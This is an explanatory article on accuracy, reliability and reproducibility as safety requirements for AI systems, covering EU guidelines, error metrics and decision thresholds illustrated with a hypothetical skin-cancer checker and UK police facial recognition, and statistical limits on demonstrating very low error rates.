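# Accuracy, reliability and reproducibility as safety requirements for AI systems, and the reporting of error rates

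## What the three requirements ask for and how they bear on harm

Governments and expert groups ask that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be accurate, reliable and reproducible, largely for safety reasons. A system is accurate if its judgements match the truth. It is reliable if it works properly across the range of inputs and situations it has to deal with, and reproducible if it behaves the same way when someone runs it again under the same conditions. Often they also ask that, where a system will sometimes be wrong, people be able to find out how likely that is.

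The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) is an influential European statement of these ideas. The Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write the guidelines. The group's draft of December 2018 listed robustness and safety as separate requirements among ten. After more than 500 public comments, the final text of April 2019 had seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety". That requirement covers accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, along with resistance to attack and fallback plans, and the group tied all of it to the principle of preventing harm.

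On accuracy, the group wanted systems to classify information correctly and to make correct predictions, recommendations and decisions, with a proper development and evaluation process to limit the damage from wrong ones. Where occasional inaccurate predictions are unavoidable, it said it is important that the system "can indicate how likely these errors are". It then asked for a high level of accuracy, especially where the system directly affects human lives. Without that second statement, a reader might conclude that an error is acceptable once users know to expect it.

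The group asked for reliability so that people can scrutinise a system and prevent unintended harm, and for reproducibility so that scientists and policy makers can accurately describe what a system does.

The Guidelines are not binding. In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a questionnaire that organisations fill in about their own systems. The first question on accuracy is whether a low level of accuracy could lead to critical or damaging results. Further questions cover whether the training data are current and representative of the place of use, whether the organisation monitors and documents accuracy, and whether the system's own operation could invalidate the assumptions behind its training. The questions on reliability and reproducibility cover logging, testing which conditions affect reproducibility,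 and tested fallback plans for errors "of whatever origin". The list has no pass marks, and the group does not guarantee that a system that does well on it is trustworthy.

### Three separate properties

Accuracy as a single figure is the share of cases that a system gets right, measured on examples that its developers kept out of training. A system can have high accuracy without being reliable or reproducible, or even close to it, as the example of clocks shows.

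A clock can meet one of the three requirements without meeting the others. A stopped clock is reproducible, because it gives the same reading every time, but it is right only twice a day. A second clock keeps perfect time except on the four days a year when its hallway freezes, when its hands jump about at random. It is right on about 99% of days, which is accurate by most standards. But it is not reliable, because it fails in a condition the household has to live with, and it is not reproducible, because two equally cold nights produce different errors. The maker of a third clock promises only that it will stay within five minutes of the true time. It does so in any room and any weather, so it is reliable. But its error varies at random within those limits, so it is not accurate enough for someone who needs the exact minute, which it shows about one time in eleven. It is not reproducible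 either, because two readings under identical conditions will usually differ.

The wandering clock counts as reliable only because somebody decided that "properly" meant "within five minutes". Reliability is always relative to such a promise and to an intended range of use, meaning the inputs, users and conditions for which the provider (whoever makes the system) claims the performance. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's ALTAI glossary defines reliability more openly, describing a reliable system as one that behaves as expected even on inputs it has never been trained or tested on. No test can establish that in full, but testers can check a system against a stated range.

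A single accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of errors a system makes. When a system looks for something, such as a disease in a scan, a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a missed case. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 1 in 100, meaning that one in every 100 people examined has it. A program that returns "healthy" for everybody is then 99% accurate and has no false positives, but it misses every sick person. ALTAI warns in a footnote that accuracy might not be the most appropriate measure for a given application, and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives as well.

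### How each failing leads to harm

An inaccurate judgement does harm when a person or machine acts on it. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the mechanism in a February 2020 column in Communications of the ACM. Any controller, human or computer, needs a model of the current state of what it controls, and it chooses actions to suit that model. According to Leveson, the most common cause of accidents from unsafe control is that the model is wrong. A pilot who does not realise that the aircraft has stalled (a false negative) will not act to recover it. A flight computer that registers a stall where there is none (a false positive) may put a sound aircraft into a dangerous state.

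Poor reliability causes harm when people trust a system's good record outside the conditions that produced it. Leveson's example is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, causing an explosion and the loss of a satellite. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for the airliner. But the subsystem had key differences in the airliner, which pilots had not heard about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

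Poor reproducibility leads to harm less directly, because an output that changes from run to run need not be wrong. But if investigators cannot reproduce a failure, they cannot vary one condition at a time to find its cause, and they will struggle to show that a repair has worked. For example, if a system fails on a certain input about once in fifty runs, an engineer who changes something and runs that input fifty more times has about a 36% chance of seeing no failure even if the change did nothing.

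Poor reproducibility may also have a social effect, because an incident that nobody can repeat is easy to discount. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s, as a case where people discounted one incident after another. They attribute this to overconfidence in the design, not to failures that nobody could repeat.

### Why a reliable system can still be unsafe

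Leveson has argued for decades that reliability and safety are different things, and that engineers who treat one as a stand-in for the other will miss many accidents. In its summary of the Guidelines, the European Commission comes close to treating the three properties as most of safety. It asks for systems that are safe, with a fallback plan, as well as accurate, reliable and reproducible, and calls this the only way to ensure that unintentional harm can be minimised and prevented.

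Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, defines a component's reliability as the probability that it will behave as specified over time and under given conditions. This is narrower than the Guidelines' "works properly", since it measures behaviour only against the written specification. Safety concerns losses, such as deaths, destroyed property or environmental damage, and Leveson holds that it is a property only of a whole system, including its people and surroundings. An engineer can establish how reliable a valve is by examining it, but must know what it connects to before judging whether it is safe.

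Her standard case is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. During the descent, the movement of the landing legs as they deployed generated spurious signals. The software treated these signals as touchdown, because its engineers had been told that was what they would mean. It shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. Both the legs and the software worked, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

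The lander failed at its one job, which was to land, so it seems that a measure of reliability for the entire system would have caught the problem. But most systems also have constraints on how they may pursue their purpose, and a system can fulfil its purpose reliably while violating them. Leveson's example, in her column in Communications of the ACM, is a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while polluting everything around it. Safety also depends on the surroundings. A gun is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but firing it in the mall is far more dangerous.

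She traces nearly all software-related accidents to unsafe requirements. Among the hundreds she has examined, she reports none in which programmers incorrectly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one expert's reading of accident reports, and it concerns software with written requirements. In a system that learns from data, the closest thing to a requirement is often the quantity developers train it to predict, and that choice can be unsafe too. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using healthcare costs as a proxy for severity of illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Such a model could predict costs accurately for every group and give identical results on every run, yet still direct care away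 from people who need it.

Conversely, a system can fail often without hurting anyone. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of AI weather prediction in aviation. Wrong forecasts may be costly, but they are typically acceptable because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?* imagined one program that works 99 times in 100 but kills twenty people on the hundredth, and another that works only 80 times in 100 but never harms anything when it fails.

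Safety and reliability sometimes conflict. Shutting down a machine may be the right way to avoid a hazard, but it makes the machine less reliable. Dulac and colleagues extend this point to people, describing operators who ignore a prescribed procedure to prevent an accident as "unreliable but safe". At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, the accident happened because the operators followed their training.

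This may take little away from the Guidelines. A contributor to another thread, *Relationship of reliability and safety*, quotes the claim from Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World*: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Another contributor fairly objected that this is easy to prove if it is about all possible systems, since one counterexample is enough. The claim is compatible with better reliability making most actual systems safer, and Dobbe allows that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents came from broken components.

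The critics also disagree somewhat. Kroll and colleagues call good benchmark performance and robustness necessary for responsible design, though not enough to establish safety, while Dobbe denies that high reliability is necessary for safety at all. The weather example suggests how to reconcile them. Forecasts can be wrong without causing a crash because pilots and instruments provide further protection. Without that protection, the forecasts would have to be right. How accurate and reliable a system must be therefore depends on what happens after a wrong output, not on the model alone, so ALTAI's opening accuracy question, about consequences, is a sensible place to start.

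### Two ways of reporting an error rate

What happens after an error depends partly on what people know about it, so the clause about indicating how likely errors are matters here too. That clause could require either a declared error rate or case-level confidence. A declared error rate is a figure the provider publishes for the whole system, showing how often it errs on a stated kind of case. Case-level confidence is the system's own estimate, attached to one output, of how likely that output is to be right.

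A system's overall error rate and the chance of error in a single case can differ a great deal even when both are correct. Suppose a provider declares that its system misreads 5% of chest scans. Out of 1,000 scans, the system reports 99% confidence for 900 and 59% confidence for the other 100. If those confidences are right, we should expect about 9 errors among the 900 and 41 among the 100. The total of 50 matches the declared 5%, but each scan had either a 1% or a 41% chance of being misread. The 5% is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, but a radiologist reading one scan needs to know which group it falls in.

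The wording of 2019 does not settle which of these the group had in mind. It is the system that "can indicate" the likelihood, which sounds like something that happens while it is running, case by case. But "these errors" refers back to occasional inaccurate predictions in general, and the likelihood of errors in general is a rate. (The EU's AI Act later made declaring accuracy a legal duty for high-risk systems.)

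In ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI covers both overall error rates and confidence in single outputs. Under transparency, it asks whether the organisation has told users about technical limitations and risks, such as the system's "level of accuracy and/ or error rates". One reason, given in a footnote elsewhere, is that users' confidence in a system depends on how well their expectations fit its actual performance. Under reliability, the group asks whether there is a proper procedure for results with a low confidence score. It does not specify the procedure, which might be to pass the case to a person or to have the system decline to answer. Either would require a confidence score for each output, which an organisation can lack even if it has published a very low error rate.

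## Deciding which errors count and how accurate the system must be

Whoever sets an accuracy requirement must decide which errors matter most and how many of each are tolerable. A hypothetical skin-cancer checker illustrates these decisions.

Suppose 10,000 people photograph a mole with the checker, and 1% of them have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The checker catches 90% of the melanomas and clears 95% of the people without melanoma.

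| | Melanoma | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The checker is right about 9,495 people, so its accuracy is 94.95%. The useless program that returns "healthy" for everybody would again score 99%.

Other measures report the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the checker flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 95%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The negative predictive value is the share of clearances that are right, here 9,405 out of 9,415, or 99.9%. Machine-learning researchers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

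It may seem odd that such a good checker is wrong in 85% of its alarms. But healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, so even 5% of them is a lot of people. With a higher base rate the alarms would be more trustworthy. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, tested a real algorithm on 603 skin lesions that dermatologists had already picked out for biopsy, and 16% of these were melanomas. If the invented checker kept its sensitivity and specificity in that clinic, 77% of its alarms would be right. (It probably wouldn't keep them, since dermatologists pick out the moles that are hard to judge.)

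A very low false-positive rate can also make up for a low base rate. London's Metropolitan Police scans faces in crowds for wanted people, who are presumably rare among passers-by. Yet according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were right, because the system raised a false alarm for only 0.0003% of faces.

Advertisers often don't say which measure their figures refer to. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) discuss a real skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, and point out that always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population. The news headline they cite calls the app 99.8% accurate "in ruling out cancer", which sounds more like a negative predictive value. The invented checker has a negative predictive value of 99.9%,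 yet it misses one melanoma in ten.

### Using costs to set the decision threshold

Many systems produce a score, such as an estimated probability of melanoma, and somebody chooses the decision threshold above which the system flags a case. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Take a mole that has probability p of being a melanoma. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Clearing it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore the cheaper option whenever

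p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss).

This is the standard rule in decision theory, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states it in the same form. The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/51, or about 2%, if a miss is 50 times as bad.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse one error is considered than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Marchetti and colleagues interpret melanoma thresholds in the same way. A dermatologist with a 2% threshold will accept up to 49 unnecessary biopsies to find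 one melanoma, and one with a 5% threshold will accept up to 19.

A positive predictive value of 15% can be acceptable when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, people should act on any risk above 2%. Someone the checker flags has a 15% risk, well above that threshold, and someone it clears has a risk of about 0.1%, well below it. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50, the checker's errors add up to 495 + 500 = 995, compared with 5,000 for clearing everybody and 9,900 for flagging everybody.

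If both errors cost 1, clearing everybody costs 100 and the checker costs 505, so the useless program now ranks above the checker, as it does on accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking systems by accuracy is the same as ranking them by total cost when both errors cost the same. Using accuracy in criminal sentencing, for example, would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, including FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability.

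People will disagree about whether a missed melanoma is 20, 50 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm, but often they don't need to agree. The invented checker beats both clearing everybody and flagging everybody as long as a miss is between 5.5 and 940 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues similarly recommend judging a system over the whole range of values that people find plausible for how bad one type of error is relative to another.

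The choice can be closer than this in practice. In the study by Marchetti and colleagues, every lesion underwent biopsy, but the dermatologists also recorded what they would have done after seeing the algorithm's score. Their decisions would have spared 171 harmless lesions a biopsy and left four melanomas without one. That is about 43 spared biopsies for each melanoma, so on these raw counts someone who puts the ratio at 50 would narrowly prefer to biopsy everything. And all four were invasive melanomas, not the earlier kind still confined to the skin's surface, which suggests that a single cost for every miss is itself a simplification. (Two of the four would have had another test or short-term monitoring instead.)

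The formula also needs probabilities that match the actual rates of disease. If a checker reports a 1% risk for a group of moles of which 4% are melanomas, a 2% threshold will clear all of them. A change in the base rate can also make the probabilities wrong. Suppose developers train a checker on photographs, half of which show melanomas, and people then use it where 1% have the disease. Unless someone corrects the scores, a score of 50% now corresponds to a real risk of 1%, and a real risk of 2% corresponds to a score of about 67%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives a threshold that accounts for both how serious each kind of error is and the new base rate.

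Finally, the rule works only if somebody can act on every alarm. If the local clinic has 200 appointments for the 585 people flagged, it will see the 200 with the highest scores. Its capacity will then determine the threshold, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is.

### The value judgements in an accuracy test

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that anyone who declares a system accurate enough has chosen which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is technical in form but involves a judgement about acceptable harm. They focus mainly on the EU's AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying a number, but the choices arise for any system.

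Choosing a metric means deciding which errors count. Precision, for example, does not include missed cases, so a developer who reports only precision leaves undetected melanomas out of the assessment. One remedy is to multiply the penalty for the worse error by some factor, like the 50 above. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this is contentious because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against, say, the efficiency of a health service. This is a fair objection to the whole cost calculation, but every threshold implies some ratio. A clinic that refuses to name one and biopsies moles with an estimated risk above 5% is acting as though a missed melanoma were as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies, and it may be better to state that number so that patients and doctors can dispute it.

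Some metrics look neutral but give some errors more weight than others. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, improves on plain accuracy because it gives the checker 92.5% and the "healthy for everybody" program only 50%. But when healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 false alarms do. That ratio comes from how rare the disease is, and may not match anyone's judgement of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

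Balancing metrics means judging how much of one kind of performance to give up for another. The F1 score, a popular way to combine precision and recall, is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low. The checker's F1 is 0.26. A tool that found only 15 of the 100 melanomas and raised two false alarms would also score 0.26, though it would leave 85 people undiagnosed instead of 10. Developers can use a weighted version that favours recall, but the weight has a non-linear effect, so an outsider will struggle to tell how much priority it gives recall.

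Reporting the metrics separately makes the priorities easier to see, but someone still has to choose a minimum for each. Marchetti and colleagues set their algorithm's threshold in advance at a level expected to catch 95% of melanomas. The algorithm caught 96.8% of them but cleared only 37.4% of the other lesions. Whether that is a good result depends on how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to avoid missing one melanoma.

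Choosing test data means deciding which groups of people the test must be able to detect errors for. The data should resemble the people and conditions in the intended range of use, but they can't do so in every respect at once. Developers commonly divide their data so that each part has the same proportions of, for example, men and women or sick and healthy people. To match sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together, they need either a very large dataset or a compromise. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the usual compromise matches each characteristic separately but not their combinations, so the figures for Black women may be unreliable even when those for Black people and for women are sound. Cameras and repeated photographs of one patient also matter when dividing the data. If photographs of the same patient end up in both the training and the test data, the result is a less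 reliable measure of accuracy on new patients.

In the study by Marchetti and colleagues, 96% of the participants were White. The algorithm caught every melanoma in the group with the darkest skin, but there were only three, too few to establish much.

### How an average hides a group

An overall figure mostly reflects performance on the largest group. Suppose the checker has 9,000 users with light skin, who have 95 melanomas between them, and 1,000 with dark skin, who have five. If it catches 88 of the 95 and two of the five, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity for people with dark skin is 40%.

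Real systems can show larger gaps. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software British police use to search for a face from a crime scene among the about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns the photographs whose similarity to the face exceeds a threshold. The laboratory tested it on a separate set of about 180,000 photographs. In the table, "right person found" refers to searches for people whose photograph was in that set. The false-match columns give the share of searches that returned somebody when the person sought was not in the set.

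| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White people | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false-match rate is 2.7%, but few people belong to a group with a rate close to that. Even the 5.5% rate for all Black people is an average of two very different rates. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the software misses people in some groups more often than in others, finding 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. A developer who reports only one type of error by group could miss this difference.

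False matches harm people in the database, who may become suspects. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The council restored the lower threshold the next month because forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

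That fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a count of potential matches includes both true and false ones. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about seven true matches in every 100. If police images were as good, most of the lost leads would have been false. But security camera footage is often worse, so true matches may score lower too. DESIblitz reports that the police lead for the database said the decision was made "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". This amounts to a judgement that a missed suspect is much worse than a false match, made on behalf of people who mostly don't know they are in the search results.

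The argument for that judgement is that a false match does little harm if somebody catches it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test emphasises that a trained user and an investigating officer must both check every match. But police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. When checks fail, the harm can be severe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* mentions a Tennessee grandmother who wrongly spent nearly six months in jail because of a face-recognition result.

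The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

### How accurate is accurate enough

The last of the four choices is the acceptance level, the performance the system must reach before anyone may put it into use. Choosing this level means judging how much harm is tolerable. There are roughly three ways to set it: requiring the system to match human performance, requiring it to match the best available system, or setting an absolute limit on harm.

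*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) proposes that an AI system should be at least as accurate as the average human, or as an existing non-AI system if that is more accurate. An AI system may add risks of its own, such as being hard to understand, so it should at least match the accuracy of whatever it replaces. Schnurr doubts that requiring even higher accuracy could make up for those risks, because the two are hard to offset against each other. The average human is an attractive benchmark because people already live with that level of error and researchers can often measure it.

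It is less clear which humans to use as the benchmark. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* pooled 19 studies of skin-cancer diagnosis. In the comparison with generalist doctors, AI had a sensitivity of 92.5% and the doctors 64.6%. In the comparison with expert dermatologists, AI had a sensitivity of 86.3% and the dermatologists 84.2%. A tool could therefore be much more sensitive than generalists but less sensitive than experts. Experts vary as well. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* found that the sensitivity of clinicians using dermoscopy, a magnified view of the skin, ranged from 42% to 97% between studies.

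Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest considering the system's role when deciding how accurate it must be. A tool that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner could perhaps do less well. If the tool only advises a doctor, the relevant comparison is between doctors with and without it. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* found that AI assistance raised clinicians' sensitivity from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%.

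Humans and machines can also make different kinds of errors, so comparing a system with humans still requires weighing those errors against each other. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* reports nearly equal results for AI and dermatologists overall, but in one direct comparison the dermatologists had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 29.3%, while an AI tool had 88.1% and 78.8%. If 16% of the lesions were melanomas, the dermatologists would be the better choice when a miss is more than about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and the tool would be better otherwise.

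Matching the best available system is a more demanding standard, and it rises as technology improves. It also protects people from an inferior tool when a better one is on the market. Schnurr worries that a single exceptional product could suddenly make every other system inadequate, which would waste what hospitals had already spent and keep competitors from catching up. He would therefore count a level of accuracy as state of the art only once it has been established for a reasonable time. He would also allow a less accurate system that offers another important benefit, if the company selling it can show that the benefit outweighs the risk. A checker for places without dermatologists might qualify. Members of the think tank that published the proposal, including Amazon and Microsoft, gave the project support or input.

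Schnurr proposes an absolute standard for cases where there is no accepted way to measure accuracy, or nothing to compare the system with. The system should be accurate enough "to avoid causing risks" to its users. No melanoma checker could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because all of them miss some cases. A workable version needs a numerical limit, such as at most five missed melanomas per 10,000 people.

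Such a limit addresses harm directly, and poor human performance doesn't loosen it. But it can also block an improvement. The hypothetical checker misses ten melanomas per 10,000 people and would fail. If the alternative is generalists who miss 35, rejecting the checker leaves people worse off. Whether a system passes also depends on the base rate, since the same checker would pass in a population where melanoma is half as common.

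For a tool like the checker, comparison with what patients would otherwise get therefore seems the better test, as long as the tool passes it for each group and not just on average. An absolute limit makes more sense where the people who bear the errors gain little from the system. People who use a skin checker accept its mistakes for the chance of an early diagnosis, but someone falsely matched through an old custody photograph never agreed to such a trade. The fact that a detective with a photo album would have done worse does little to justify the error to that person.

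## Estimating the error rate from tests, and the limits for rare errors

An acceptance level such as "at most five missed melanomas per 10,000 people" applies to a system's true error rate, which is its rate across all the cases it will ever handle. Testers cannot observe that rate directly, so they must infer it from the errors they find in a sample of cases.

### From a measured rate to a confidence interval

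Suppose a test of the invented skin-cancer checker includes 100 melanomas, and the checker misses ten. Its measured miss rate is 10%, but a different 100 melanomas would probably have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the checker's true miss rate were 17.6%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of missing ten or fewer. The chance of missing ten or more would also be only 2.5% if the true rate were 4.9%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 4.9% to 17.6%.

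The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This is not quite the same as a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 4.9% and 17.6%, because that chance would also depend on what people knew about the checker before the test.

Halving the width of a 95% confidence interval takes about four times as many test cases. For rare errors, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many errors the testers have seen. With x errors, the interval extends roughly 1.96/√x of the measured rate in each direction, so estimating a rate to within a fifth of its value takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 errors. That means about 9,600 cases at an error rate of 1%, and about 96,000 at 0.1%.

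### The rule of three

Often nobody needs the exact rate, only assurance that it is below some limit. The best result a test can give is then no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

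For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent tests without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 tests without an error support the claim "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Each error that turns up makes the same claim more expensive:

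| Errors seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed for "below 1%" | Tests needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |

The rule of three is inaccurate for very small samples. In the study by Marchetti and colleagues, the darkest-skinned group had only three melanomas, and none were missed. For that group, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 100% on the miss rate, while the exact formula gives 63%.

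A system must also be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing a test that allows no errors. To support "at most five missed melanomas per 10,000 people" with no misses, testers need about 6,000 people. A checker that misses four per 10,000 meets the limit, but it would check 6,000 people without a miss only about 9% of the time. To give such a checker a fair chance of passing, testers need a much larger test that allows some errors.

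### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Some industries require error rates far below 0.1%. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the practices from which AI testing could learn. Even at this rate, one critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once across 1,000 aircraft in 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). But by the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets the target would take three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

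*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years, and one failure is not enough for a good estimate.

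Engineers had hoped to do better by learning from the bugs they fixed. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the improvement after each fix and extrapolates from it. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in that experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

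Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging runs into this limit. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain are harder to find and removing them helps less. In their example, a command-and-control system, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so hours without failure before the fix don't fully count as evidence that the repaired program is reliable.

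If someone starts with no opinion about a piece of software and sees it run for t hours without a failure, they can give it a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 9,000 is only 10%. A 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

The obstacle here is mostly time, but some systems can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day in use, and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the flight-software target takes about 1.3 years. Many AI systems are in a similar position. A skin checker that needs a tenth of a second per photograph could work through three million in three and a half days, if that many photographs with reliable diagnoses were available.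 Looking back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. But they find the basic problem unchanged after 20 years, and some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for its predecessor at Sizewell B.

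One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such a number. According to the 1993 paper, guidelines for the UK nuclear industry said that a safety analysis must never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, supporting a figure of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a lot of testing but achievable.

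### The record of driverless cars

In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were at least as safe. The rule of three gives 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

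That is the easiest of the three claims they considered. The table gives the miles needed for each, with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

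At the mileage in the last row, the cars have an 80% chance of passing if they really are 20% safer. With 5 billion miles, that chance would be only 50%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone would not let developers show, before release, that their cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

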